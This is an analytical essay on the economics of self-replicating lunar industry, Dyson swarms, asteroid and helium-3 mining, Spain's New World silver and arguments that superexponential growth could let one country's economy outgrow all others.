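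The model has two main versions, both lasting about 20 years. With the machines working at full speed, 41 tonnes landed from Earth grow into 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. At half speed, 12 tonnes grow into 156 tonnes and 60 robots. The slower version costs less to launch and leaves time for repairs and experiments, but it ends with less than 1/250 as much equipment. Metzger later described the larger version as 42 tonnes growing into 100,000 tonnes, probably confusing the tonnage with the number of robots.

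### Why computer chips decide the outcome

Electronics account for about 390 kilograms, or 5 per cent, of the mass of the first set of machines. Shipping them from Earth is easy while the industry is small. But if a 40,000-tonne industry tripled in a year, the 80,000 tonnes it added would include 4,000 tonnes of electronics at the same 5 per cent share. That is nearly ten times the mass of the International Space Station, which is about 420 tonnes.

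Importing only the chips postpones the problem. If chips make up one ten-thousandth of the mass of new equipment, the same industry needs 8 tonnes of them in the first year, about the mass of the original shipment, and 157,000 tonnes a year nine years later. At this growth rate, cutting the imported share by 90% delays reaching any given import tonnage by only about two years. Imports keep growing with the industry until the share reaches zero.

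This is why Metzger and colleagues want chip factories on the Moon by the fifth generation. They say that if the lunar industry misses its targets for making electronics, it can grow more slowly. That would keep the launches affordable, but the supply of chips from Earth would then limit its growth. The lunar industry would be an expensive branch of a country's home industry, and a chip shortage at home would stop its expansion on the Moon.

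Making chips on the Moon is also the least certain step. The plan needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The paper predicts that within a couple of decades robots will build these "as easily as human workers build them on Earth", citing the general progress of robotics. The plan makes the task easier by accepting chips with fewer transistors than those made on Earth.

However, the robots need computing power just when they start to depend on chips made on the Moon. Metzger estimates that mouse-level intelligence requires 100 billion instructions a second, which cheap workstation processors had reached by 2011. A lunar plant would have to make chips about that fast, or its robots would need many slower chips working together, which would add weight and use more power.

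### From one small power station to the whole Sun

In the faster version, the fifth generation uses 10¹⁵ joules a year, or about 32 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Metzger and colleagues then stop calculating by generation and triple the figure every year. Matching US energy use requires 100,000-fold growth, which takes just under eleven years at that rate.

| Energy use reached | Years if it triples each year | Years if it doubles each year |
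|---|---|---|
| Same as the United States | 11 | 17 |
| A million times the United States | 23 | 37 |
| Everything the Sun gives off | 40 | 63 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the same multiplication. The industry has to slow down long before then.

Tripling is also a generous choice, because it assumes that every set of machines builds two more sets a year, which is the most the paper allows. The paper's own industry grows more slowly on average while it is getting started. To go from 7.7 tonnes to 40,000 in twelve years, or six two-year steps, it has to grow just over twofold a year. Over twenty years, it has to grow only about one and a half times a year. A possible reply is that bad alloys slow the early generations and that growth should speed up once the alloys improve. Even so, nobody has shown that an industry of this kind would triple every year, and if it only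 doubled, it would pass the United States six years later.

The comparison with the American economy is looser still. Metzger and colleagues predict when the industry will exceed the energy use of the United States, then say in the next sentence that it will exceed the US economy a million times over. Energy use is a fair rough guide to how much material an industry can process, but the value of that material depends on demand for it. A lunar refinery uses a great deal of energy to separate oxygen from rock, and the result may be mediocre iron, whereas Americans use some of their energy to run hospitals and design software.

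### What the results are sensitive to

The industry's final size depends heavily on how much sunlight its site gets. On some peaks near the lunar poles, solar panels that turn to follow the Sun might work for 70 per cent of each lunar month. Closer to the equator, the figure is 40 per cent. Moving from a polar peak to a site nearer the equator cuts the power by less than half, but it cuts the industry's final size by more than a factor of ten, because the loss compounds with every generation. The plan therefore depends on getting one of a limited number of good sites.

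The printers' speed matters just as much. Commercial machines at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of metal or plastic an hour, while the main version assumes 0.5, which Metzger and colleagues admit is high. At the slower speed, each generation could need up to ten years to build the next, while machines break down and operators on Earth have to be paid.

Sending more printers doesn't help much, because the industry then has to reproduce the printers too. A 300-kilogram printer making 0.1 kilograms an hour, 70 per cent of the time, needs almost six months to print its own mass. The paper's figure is about three months, which looks like an arithmetical error. Its better suggestion is to print moulds and cast the parts in iron or aluminium, which according to the paper should easily reach a kilogram an hour. Casting is old and well understood, so slow production may be the easiest to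 solve of the problems the paper raises.

The estimate of 41 tonnes landed is based on the assumption that one robot takes four weeks to assemble an average machine in the first generation and eight weeks in the last, as the machines get more complicated. If the robots are three times faster, the mass landed falls to about 12 tonnes. If they are three times slower, it rises to 83 tonnes, because more robots have to come from Earth early on. The alternative to sending more robots is to take another six to eight years to build the industry.

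Metzger and colleagues find these results encouraging because the industry still grows in nearly every version. But slow printers, a poor site and clumsy robots would compound one another's effects, and a rival with a better site or better robots could overtake a country that started first.

### Costs and breakdowns

The low price given by Metzger and colleagues covers only launches, and they acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of developing the machines, landing them and employing the operators. At $10,000 a kilogram to low Earth orbit, and with four kilograms needed in orbit for every one that lands near a lunar pole, the 100-tonne seed would cost $4 billion to launch and their 12 tonnes would cost about $0.5 billion. SpaceX was then promising $1,500 to $2,400 a kilogram on its Falcon Heavy rocket, which would cut the launch cost of the 12 tonnes to roughly $100 million.

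Metzger attempted a fuller estimate three years later. The International Space Station cost about $150 billion for its 420 tonnes, or $360 million a tonne. Applying that rate to the 48 to 168 tonnes that would have to reach orbit gives $17 billion to $60 billion. He thinks the true cost should be far lower, since factory robots don't need to meet the safety standards of a crewed spacecraft and many would be identical. That may be so, but lunar industry would also require inventing a refinery that processes lunar soil, which the space station did not.

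The original calculation allows for breakdowns only roughly, by retiring most machines after two years whether or not they have failed. He writes that this "may prove far too simplistic" without people nearby to find faults and repair equipment, so he proposes setting up the industry beside an outpost with a small crew. He cites an earlier study that put the cost of an ice-mining outpost for two to four people at $88 billion over 16 years. On that basis, the industry and the outpost together would take just under 30 per cent of the civil space budgets of the countries that built the space station.

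A rich country could afford that if it really wanted to, but it is a bigger undertaking than a few rocket launches, and Metzger imagines a coalition of nations paying for it. If several countries built the industry together, none of them would get the lead over the others that he and his colleagues had warned about.

### What has been done by late 2026

Landing is still difficult. Before 2025, every private lander that reached the lunar surface had crashed or fallen on its side, according to Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed* (2026). In March 2025, American company Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost landed upright, worked through 346 hours of daylight and lost power after sunset. A two-year generation of lunar machinery would have to last about 25 lunar days and nights, although the nights are shorter on the polar peaks.

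Dinner (2026), in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*, calls Firefly's earlier Blue Ghost landing the first completely successful one by a company. Firefly plans to send another lander to the south pole in 2029. Kelso (2026), a former Space Shuttle flight director who later managed the development of a commercial lander, points out in *Landing is only the beginning* that one successful landing doesn't show that a lander's design suits repeated deliveries to the same area. The plan for lunar industry depends on such deliveries, because nearly every generation would need new electronics from Earth, and these would land close to expensive machinery.

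In October 2026, NASA (2026) announced that another lander, Griffin from Voyager Technologies, had passed tests for its part in the agency's planned Moon Base. Gohd (2026) reported in *Private Griffin moon lander gets put to the test* that it was due to launch before the end of the year. Companies are also developing the landers that will carry astronauts, according to Beckinger (2026) in *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*.

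Prospecting has been less successful. The plan relies on polar ice to make plastics and rubber as well as fuel, but nobody has yet measured the ice properly from the lunar surface. Intuitive Machines, a Texan company, landed a NASA drill near the south pole four days after Blue Ghost touched down, but the lander fell on its side and ran out of power before the drill could dig.

China's Chang'e-7 was to be the next serious attempt to find water on the Moon. Xinhua's *Carrier rocket for China's Chang'e-7 lunar probe arrives at launch site* (2026) describes a mission that would orbit, land, rove and hop, exploring permanently shadowed craters and surveying the south pole's resources. Kovac (2026), in *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon*, reported that the launch had slipped to 2027. Both China and the United States plan to use the ice at their future bases, though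 neither yet knows how much there is or how accessible it is.

Refining is at an earlier stage. Metzger and colleagues based their chemical plants partly on machines that made oxygen from volcanic soil, which they and their collaborators had tested on Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010. When Metzger's team wrote, NASA had field-tested only basic oxygen production, and the team expected engineers to adapt the other processes from industry on Earth.

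Power is closer to what the plan needs. In 2025, NASA asked companies for a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, which would run the first set of machines and leave a third of its output unused.

Asteroid mining is much further off than lunar mining. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back about 120 grams from the asteroid Bennu in 2023, the largest asteroid sample so far. The excavators in the lunar plan would dig up that much soil every 22 seconds. AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine asteroids for metal, launched a small probe in February 2025 to photograph an asteroid and soon lost contact with it.

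When SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company in February 2026, Musk wrote that factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher could one day send huge numbers of AI satellites into deep space. The 2013 paper didn't consider this use for lunar industry. Computing satellites could earn money without bringing any material back to Earth, but they would need more chips than anything in the paper.

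Robotics has progressed roughly on schedule. Metzger and colleagues expected machines that learn through feedback by 2030, and in 2016 Metzger described a factory robot that had learned overnight to pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin. He also described a Japanese factory where robots build about 50 other robots a day and can run for a month without supervision. That factory does not mine its own ore or make its own chips. Better AI should help with design, fault-finding and remote control, but AI alone can't determine how much ice there is or whether a gearbox will survive two years of lunar dust. Metzger and colleagues thought in 2013 that work could begin immediately, but more than a decade later nobody has landed the first 7.7 tonnes.

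### A swarm around the Sun

Using material from the Moon and asteroids would be a first step towards a Dyson swarm, the largest project in this literature. The swarm would be a fleet of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If it caught all the sunlight and converted a third of it into useful power, it would supply about 40 trillion times as much energy as the United States uses.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build a Dyson swarm, a vast group of solar collectors orbiting the sun, while studying why we see no sign of aliens. They wanted to know whether a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, which would take a lot of energy. Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, calls their work a striking example of exploratory engineering, which means working out a detailed and plausible route to a technology that does not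 yet exist.

One proposal is to take Mercury apart, because it is close to the Sun and consists mostly of metal. Machines on the surface would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use a tenth of the power to throw material into space, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest of the power would be used to process the material or be lost. Half of the material would become solar collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury so that the machines could throw more.

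With these figures, a collector takes less than three days to supply the energy for making and launching another like it, so energy hardly limits the project. The main constraint is an assumed five-year delay while factories turn the rock into collectors and move them into place. In five years, the first square kilometre of panels could power the launch of enough material for about 670 more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

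The area of collectors grows roughly threefold a year on average, about the rate that Metzger and his colleagues chose, but for different reasons. In the lunar plan, growth depends on how quickly printers and refineries can make more of themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg count only the collectors. They assume that the diggers, launchers and factories multiply fast enough to keep up, on the principle that machines can eventually do any task that people can do. As support they cite the 1980 NASA factory, which was designed but never built. This amounts to assuming full closure, which the lunar plan is meant to reach over six generations.

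They also pay little attention to heat, remarking only that cooling the planet's core might be a problem. Heat would be a very large problem, because the machines would lose nine-tenths of their energy as waste heat while lifting most of Mercury in four years. If even a hundredth of that heat stayed on the planet, the surface would reach about 3,500 kelvin, hot enough to boil iron. Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvin would stretch the job to a thousand years or more, unless the machines also built gigantic radiators.

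A swarm doesn't need all of Mercury. The figure of half the planet's mass is for iron half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect builders to use film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Excluding the struts and generators, the film would take a thousandth of Mercury's mass. With the surface at 1,000 kelvin, lifting that material would take about 400 years if all the waste heat stayed on the planet, and about four if only a hundredth did.

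Asteroids could also supply the material for the film. It would use about a seventh of the asteroid belt's mass, and asteroids have such weak gravity that lifting material off them takes almost no energy. But the belt is several times as far from the Sun as Mercury, so builders would have to move the material inwards or cover a far larger area with it.

The 31 years begin only once somebody has self-copying machines and the AI to run them, so the figure is not a forecast. Armstrong and Sandberg consider that technology plausible "over the next few millennia".

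## What minerals from space would be worth

A company or a government might mine an asteroid and sell the metal long before anyone takes Mercury apart. Press reports value such asteroids at enormous sums. The best known is Psyche, a large asteroid between Mars and Jupiter that seems to be rich in metal, and NASA has a probe on the way there. The usual figure for its metals is $10 quintillion, more than 80,000 times the world's annual economic output. The economist Daniel Sutter thinks somebody made that number up.

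Most of these figures come from multiplying an estimated tonnage by today's price. But that price depends on how little of the metal is for sale, and a seller with a thousand years' supply would not get it. Lane and Knecht (2023) put the profit from the ten most cost-effective asteroids at around $1.5 trillion in *Oversight Hearing on "The Mineral Supply Chain and the New Space Race"*, a memo for Republican members of the House subcommittee that heard Autry. They add that so much metal could rapidly devalue minerals on Earth. That would also wipe out much of the $1.5 trillion. Autry himself told the subcommittee that prices would "adjust significantly".

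Economists were late to study what minerals from space would be worth. In *Prospects for Mining Asteroids*, Dahl, Gilbert and Lange (2019) wrote that they knew of no earlier paper that carefully modelled how asteroid metal would affect markets on Earth. According to Corrado, Cropper and Rao (2023), in *Space exploration and economic growth*, the research since then gives lower valuations than the press does.

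### Doubling the supply of platinum

Platinum is a good metal to test because it is valuable enough to be worth carrying. *Will AstroForge Collapse the PGM Market?* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that mines produced about 170 tonnes of platinum in 2024, and uses a price of $60,000 a kilogram for platinum and related metals. At that price, a year's mined platinum is worth $10.2 billion. If a space mission brought back another 170 tonnes in one year while existing mines produced as much as before, the headline value of its cargo would also be $10.2 billion.

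The cargo's value would depend on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is a constant ε, doubling the supply multiplies the price by 2^(−1/ε). For example, if ε is 0.5, the price falls to a quarter of its original level.

| Elasticity of demand | New price per kg | Revenue of all sellers | Revenue from the cargo |
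|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $3,750 | $1.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 0.5 | $15,000 | $5.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 1 | $30,000 | $10.2 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 2 | $42,400 | $14.4 billion | $7.2 billion |

*A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining* (Hein, Matheson and Fries, 2018) treats platinum's elasticity as below one. That is reasonable over a few years, because a carmaker needs a certain amount for each catalytic converter and won't sell many more cars if platinum gets cheaper. With elasticity below one, doubling the amount of platinum sold lowers total revenue. Over decades engineers would find new uses for cheap platinum, so the lower rows of the table may describe the long run better.

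Some existing mines would also close, which helps the space miner. If they cut output by half a tonne for every tonne that arrives from space, and ε is 0.5, the price settles at about $26,700 and the cargo brings in $4.5 billion, still less than half the headline figure.

The money the seller loses goes to everyone who buys platinum, including buyers in rival countries. A nation that flooded the market would give Chinese factories the same discount as its own, unless it kept the metal at home or sold it slowly. Selling slowly would keep the price up but bring in only a modest income each year.

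### Metals for sale on Earth

In a 2020 journal article, Hein and colleagues examined what would make a mining mission profitable. They assumed a 150-kilogram spacecraft that costs $1 million per kilogram to build and $35,000 per kilogram to launch, and that mines for 100 days. In the cautious version of the platinum case, one mission a year repays the development costs after five and a half years if platinum sells at $70,000 a kilogram. But only ten parts per million of the rock is platinum, so the spacecraft has to process its own mass of rock every three seconds. Hein and colleagues call this rate very high. At $30,000 a kilogram, the only cautious version that breaks even within ten years uses ten small spacecraft per mission.

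When Hein and colleagues let the price respond, the result depends on how much mines on Earth cut production for each kilogram that arrives from space. If they cut a full kilogram, the price holds and the space miner breaks even within a year. Hein and colleagues think 0.4 or 0.6 of a kilogram is more likely, and at those levels mining platinum in space is hardly ever profitable. Their demand curve is a straight line with an elasticity of about 0.3, and it reaches a price of zero once supply has grown by roughly 30 per cent. It therefore works only for small shipments, not the very large ones that enthusiasts have in mind.

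Nachtrieb and Smith are more optimistic about costs. They draw on the example of AstroForge, the Californian company that lost its first probe in 2025, which projects a profit margin of about 85 per cent. In their simplest calculation, they assume the world buys a constant 400 tonnes of platinum-group metals a year.

| | Today | Peak of the rush | After asteroids supply everything |
|---|---|---|---|
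| Price per tonne | $60 million | $60 million | $11 million |
| Sellers' revenue per year | $24 billion | $24 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Sellers' profit per year | $2.4 billion | $19.2 billion | $0.4 billion |

While mines on Earth still set the price, asteroid miners make large profits. Those profits attract competitors, who add capacity until the price falls close to the cost of mining in space. The first movers' advantage is therefore real but temporary, and Nachtrieb and Smith advise companies to get in early. Even the peak profit is less than a tenth of one per cent of American GDP. The calculation also takes AstroForge's costs largely on trust, and nobody has yet mined an asteroid.

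*Microbial biomining from asteroidal material onboard the international space station* describes a fungus that extracted 11.9 per cent of the palladium in a sample of meteorite. The paper estimates that a 1,000-cubic-metre tank under the same conditions would yield only about $10 worth of palladium.

Some Chinese specialists share these doubts. Ji Wu said in the interview *China catches up in commercial space* that bringing precious metals back to sell apparently would not be very profitable, and that companies were turning to lunar water instead. Autry fears that China will corner the market in space metals, but he is assuming that China wants to do so.

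The best economic case for space metals concerns pollution. *Mining in space could spur sustainable growth* (Fleming, Lange and colleagues, 2023) examines what would happen if launch costs, which fell twentyfold in a decade, kept falling. In its model, as Corrado and colleagues summarise it, the best plan is to invest in mines on Earth at first, spend some years on research, and then move investment sharply into space, where output eventually overtakes the Earth's. Limits on carbon emissions drive the switch, and tighter limits bring it forward. The model shows how the world could keep using more metal with less damage, but not that companies would make the switch unprompted or that the first country to do so would gain an advantage over others.

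### Fuel and materials for use in space

A litre of water costs almost nothing on Earth but is expensive in orbit because it has to be launched. Mining therefore looks more promising when the customers are in space. Lane and Knecht describe a camp of "limited optimists" who believe in this market but not in selling metal on Earth.

A rocket leaving Earth can deliver about 2 per cent of its launch mass to the high, elongated orbit from which satellites move to their final positions, while a rocket leaving the Moon can deliver about 48 per cent. Metzger (2023), in *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant*, argues that lunar fuel is competitive if shipping machines to the Moon, running them from Earth and digging up ice in the cold raise costs by less than this factor of 24. He calculates that the equipment must produce about 35 times its own mass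 in fuel before it wears out. One design, which heats the ground under a tent and traps the vapour, should produce 400 to 550 times its mass, while strip mining is closer to the threshold. He concludes that lunar fuel can undercut fuel from Earth "no matter how low launch costs go".

Other engineers have found the opposite. C. A. Jones and colleagues, whom Metzger quotes, calculated in 2019 that lunar fuel would cost 97 per cent more than fuel from Earth. Metzger replies that they judged a whole industry by one poor design in its first year of operation. The criticism is fair, but his own ratios come from the designers of equipment that nobody has run on the Moon, and he assumes it will work as they describe. He accepts that abrasive dust may be the most serious threat to its reliability.

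Cheap launches also lower the price a fuel seller can charge. *Project CERES* (2026) proposes a refuelling station at Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, and values water there at the cost of importing it. Delivering a kilogram to Ceres requires 6.3 kilograms in low Earth orbit, so the water is worth $6,300 a kilogram if launches cost $1,000 a kilogram, and $630 if they cost $100. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) estimates that SpaceX's prices could fall below $200 a kilogram by about 2035 if the company flew its Starship rocket some 1,800 times and costs kept falling with experience as they have so far.

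This matters for the water-mining case of Hein and colleagues, which assumes that water sells for $20,000 a kilogram. Water is so much more common than platinum that the spacecraft can take over an hour to process its own mass of rock, and each mission delivers about 15 tonnes. But under their cautious cost estimates, a mission loses money if the price drops below about $11,000 a kilogram. Cheaper launches barely reduce those costs because nearly all the money goes on building the spacecraft, so the miner also needs cheap, mass-produced spacecraft.

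There is already some demand for fuel in space. Metzger's paper cites Daniel Faber of OrbitFab, a company that plans to refuel satellites, as saying that operators had discarded about 200 spacecraft in ten years for lack of propellant. Faber valued them at $100 billion, presumably their cost when new. Settlements would need metal as well as fuel. *Asteroid Mining to Sustain a Mars Colony* (2026) proposes asteroids as an extra source for a city on Mars, but calls the economics for buyers on Earth debatable. The market can't be larger than the activity it serves, though. The entire space economy came to $686 billion in 2025, according to Space Foundation figures quoted in *Space Capitalism Has a Permission Problem*. That is about 0.6 per cent of world output. Lunar activities grew by 43 per cent that year but are a small part of the total.

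### Helium-3

Helium-3 is the only lunar material that might be worth bringing to Earth at present prices. Physicists use it to detect neutrons and to reach very low temperatures, including those some quantum computers need. Titarenko, on the Ukrainian technology site Gagadget, puts its price at about $18 million a kilogram.

Lunar soil contains very little helium-3, about 4 parts per billion on average, according to the review *Lunar Resources* (2014). The richest sample so far had about 10. At the average concentration, a tonne of soil holds about $72 worth of helium-3, and a kilogram of helium-3 takes 250,000 tonnes of soil, even if the machines recover every atom. The excavators in Metzger's lunar factory, which dig 20 kilograms an hour, would need about 1,400 years to dig that much soil.

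Interlune, a company in Seattle, wants to extract helium-3 from lunar soil with much larger machines. In August 2026, it announced that it had put ordinary helium into simulated lunar soil and extracted it again to test its equipment on Earth (Interlune, 2026). Boyle (2026) reported in *Interlune raises $5M for initiatives that go beyond mining the moon* that the company raised $5 million for lunar infrastructure a month later. That sum would buy less than 300 grams of helium-3.

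Selling laboratories a few kilograms of helium-3 a year might make a decent business, but the grand claims are about using it as fusion fuel. Fusing a kilogram of helium-3 with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would release about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules. If a power station turned half of that into electricity and sold it at five cents a kilowatt-hour, it would earn about $4 million. At today's price the fuel alone would cost over four times as much, so helium-3 would have to become far cheaper before it could power the world.

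Generating the world's electricity from helium-3 would take about 380 tonnes a year, and three full space shuttles could lift at most about 75, so Ouyang Ziyuan's remark that three flights a year could carry enough for everyone is also wrong. To supply 380 tonnes, miners would have to process some 95 billion tonnes of lunar soil a year, around ten times the weight of all the coal mined annually on Earth. Nobody has built a power station that could run on helium-3.

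### Why cheap metal adds little and a cut-off costs a lot

Economists have a more general reason to doubt that minerals from space would make a nation dominant: the metals and ores mined worldwide are worth roughly 1 per cent of world output. Jones and Tonetti's calculation for software also applies to metal. Assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, free and unlimited metal would raise output by about 1 per cent, because people would still need everything else that goes into a car or a building.

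The Earth is also in no danger of running out of metal soon. Mining companies report as "reserves" only what they can extract profitably at current prices, so reserves grow when higher prices make poorer ore worth digging. *Endangering the integrity of science by misusing unvalidated models and untested assumptions* notes that a 1970s report for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with limits to growth, treated reserves as fixed. The scare it caused set off a boom in exploration. High prices also encourage recycling and the search for substitutes. *Mass-Balance-Consistent Geological Stock Accounting* reports geologists' view that the crust contains orders of magnitude more metal than companies report as reserves, but warns that environmental and social problems will probably limit mining well before the metal runs out. That warning supports Fleming and colleagues' argument more than it supports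 the argument about dominance.

However, a small share of output is a poor guide to the damage from a sudden shortage. In the same formula, suppose an input accounts for 1 per cent of costs and a country loses nine-tenths of its supply.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain if the input becomes unlimited | Loss if supply falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 39% |

When an input is harder to replace, a country gains less from having plenty of it and suffers more from being cut off. A whole economy would adapt before it lost 39 per cent of its output, but individual factories can stop quickly. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and within weeks Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for several days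 because it could not get enough magnets. Lane and Knecht count 26 critical minerals for which the United States relies on imports from China.

So control of a mineral can give a country real power to coerce others. But asteroids seem a poor source of protection against this threat. A typical asteroid contains about half a gram of neodymium per tonne, while the Earth's crust contains 27 grams, according to a table in *Bioleaching as a biotechnological tool for metal recovery*. The crust is also about fifteen times richer in dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, and the ore in a working mine is far richer than the crust. China's hold also depends mainly on refining. It mines about 60 per cent of the world's critical minerals but processes about 85 per cent. A country that brought home lunar ore but had not built refineries would have to send the ore to China.

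Opening a mine and a refinery on Earth is also much cheaper. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to put $400 million into the company that owns the Californian rare-earth mine Autry described, and guaranteed it a minimum price. A single asteroid mission could cost several times as much. Space mining makes more sense for platinum-group metals, which come mostly from South Africa and Russia. It may also make sense for cobalt and nickel, since metallic asteroids hold more than a thousand times as much nickel per tonne as Earth's crust. However, *Assessing the metal and rare earth element mining potential of undifferentiated asteroids* (2025) concludes that even this work is so large and complex that countries will have to collaborate.

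None of this undermines Autry's other argument, that the technology matters more than the minerals because automated machines that can mine the Moon could also reach deep ores on Earth. Corrado and colleagues report some evidence for such benefits. American space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised GDP by an average of 2.2 per cent after 20 years, though activity since the 1980s has raised it by only about 0.9 per cent. Those gains came from inventions such as satellite navigation, which foreigners now use as freely as Americans.

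### What silver did for Spain

Spain is one good historical example of a state that gained a vast new source of metal and kept its rivals away from the mines. Spaniards found the silver mountain of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, in 1545 and rich Mexican deposits soon afterwards. In *American Treasure and the Price Revolution in Spain* (1934), the American economist Earl Hamilton used the port of Seville's records to count nearly 17,000 tonnes of silver and about 180 tonnes of gold arriving between 1503 and 1660, not including smuggled metal.

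Spanish prices rose roughly fourfold over the sixteenth century. Hamilton attributed the rise to the silver, but later historians pointed out that prices had begun to climb before the largest shipments came, and that a growing population pushed up the price of food. Silver was still surely a large part of the cause, and the effect resembles the platinum example. By 1600, a kilogram of silver bought about a quarter of what it had a century earlier.

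In *The Curse of Moctezuma* (2005), the economic historian Mauricio Drelichman found signs that silver had hurt Spanish industry in the second half of the sixteenth century. Spaniards who had grown rich on silver spent some of it on things that nobody could import, such as housing and local services. The prices of these rose faster than the prices of importable goods. Wages and rents followed, so a Spanish weaver's costs rose while he competed with Flemish cloth whose price had hardly moved. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the trouble that natural gas caused for manufacturers in the Netherlands in the 1960s.

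Silver did buy Spain military power. The Crown took a fifth of the output as tax, and in Philip II's later years American treasure brought in perhaps a quarter of his revenue. More importantly, bankers in Genoa would lend against the silver due on the next fleet. With their money, Philip kept a large army fighting in the Netherlands for decades and sent the Armada against England in 1588. He also stopped paying his creditors four times. The silver went to soldiers, bankers and foreign suppliers, and much of it ended up in China.

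Spain was the leading power in Europe for about a century, longer than the price objection alone would predict. It lost that position to countries with no silver mines. The Dutch and the English sold goods to Spain and its colonies for silver, and built better ships and tax systems. *American Treasure and the Decline of Spain* (2022), by Carlos Charotti, Nuno Palma and João Pereira dos Santos, estimates the whole effect of the treasure by comparing Spain with a weighted mix of other European countries. It estimates that Spanish income per person was about 40 per cent higher by 1600 than it would have been without the treasure, and about 40 per cent lower by 1750. Such a comparison cannot fully separate the effect of silver from the effects of Spain's wars and bad government, but silver paid for the wars and made it easier for kings to govern without consulting anyone.

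### Selling metal and owning factories

The comparison with Spain has an important limit, because silver was mostly money. More of it let Spain buy a larger share of what Europe made, but it didn't help anyone make more. In the lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues describe, metal is made into machines that produce more metal.

Prices on Earth hardly matter to an owner of space minerals who isn't selling them there. The objections about falling prices are therefore strong against Autry's and Arneri's near-term case and the $10 quintillion valuation of Psyche, but much weaker against the long-term case, in which a country gains the capacity to build things rather than export income.

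They still affect how such an industry gets started. Somebody has to pay for the rockets, chips and operators for about 20 years, and if mineral sales can't cover the bill, taxpayers or very patient investors must.

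## How one country's economy could outgrow all others

Once one country has an industry that expands by itself, others can build their own. In the earlier example of two nations landing machinery on the Moon, the first kept a fixed proportional lead. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that superexponential growth would widen that lead. He calls this the Superexponential Growth Argument and says his conclusions are tentative.

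### Why the larger economy pulls away

The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one. Davidson expects such ratios to rise once machines can do all the work, because countries would then grow faster as they got larger. He represents this with an equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's initial size, t is the time in years, and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate.

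Suppose k is 0.01, and two countries, A and B, start at sizes 2 and 1.

| Year | A | B | A divided by B | A's growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

The ratio takes 40 years to rise from 2 to 6 and only nine more to reach 51. In year 50 the equation makes A infinitely large, which physical limits would prevent. B reaches A's starting size of 2 in the same year, so it is following A's path 50 years behind and would catch up 50 years after A reached those limits.

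If a rival follows the leader's path with a fixed delay, faster growth can greatly widen the gap between their economies. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, and the leader is still 14 years ahead, its economy is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. This requires the leader to keep up that pace for 14 years, and the rival to repeat every step at the leader's original speed without finding short cuts by watching the leader.

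Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a similar point about shorter leads in a 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that if American companies discover a new material a few months before European ones, the lead hardly matters while a product takes 24 months to come off the production line. The same lead would matter more as factories and testing speed up.

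Davidson's equation doesn't describe how countries grow at present. It implies that the United States should grow eight times as fast as Britain, but it doesn't grow that fast, largely because British companies can buy American machines and use American ideas. Trade is the first objection Davidson considers.

### Why a leader needs half the world's output

Davidson argues that when countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else traded together, the other bloc would be three times its size and would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trade. It could then insist on trade deals that preserved its lead.

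He doubts that the United States could raise its share of the world economy from a quarter to a half by negotiating trade with countries one at a time. Its bargaining position would be weak because its share would shrink towards nothing if the talks failed, and a century of trade hasn't given it a majority.

A country with a bare majority of world output would also take a very long time to outgrow the rest almost completely. In Davidson's equation, an economy that starts r times as large as all the others combined must grow 98/(r − 1)-fold before it produces 99 per cent of the total.

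| Leader's starting share | Growth needed to reach 90% of output | Growth needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold | 2,401-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 196-fold |
| 67% | 8-fold | 98-fold |
| 73% | 5-fold | 59-fold |

A bloc that began with 51 per cent would have to grow almost 200-fold to reach 90 per cent. In that time, a war, a better robot or the loss of one member could easily put the other side ahead.

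The threshold is half only because Davidson gives every country the same k, as if they all got the new technology at the same time. A country with much better AI would have a higher k for a while. If it had a quarter of world output, it would need a k more than three times everyone else's to outgrow them. A technical lead can therefore make up for a smaller economy, but only if it is large and lasts.

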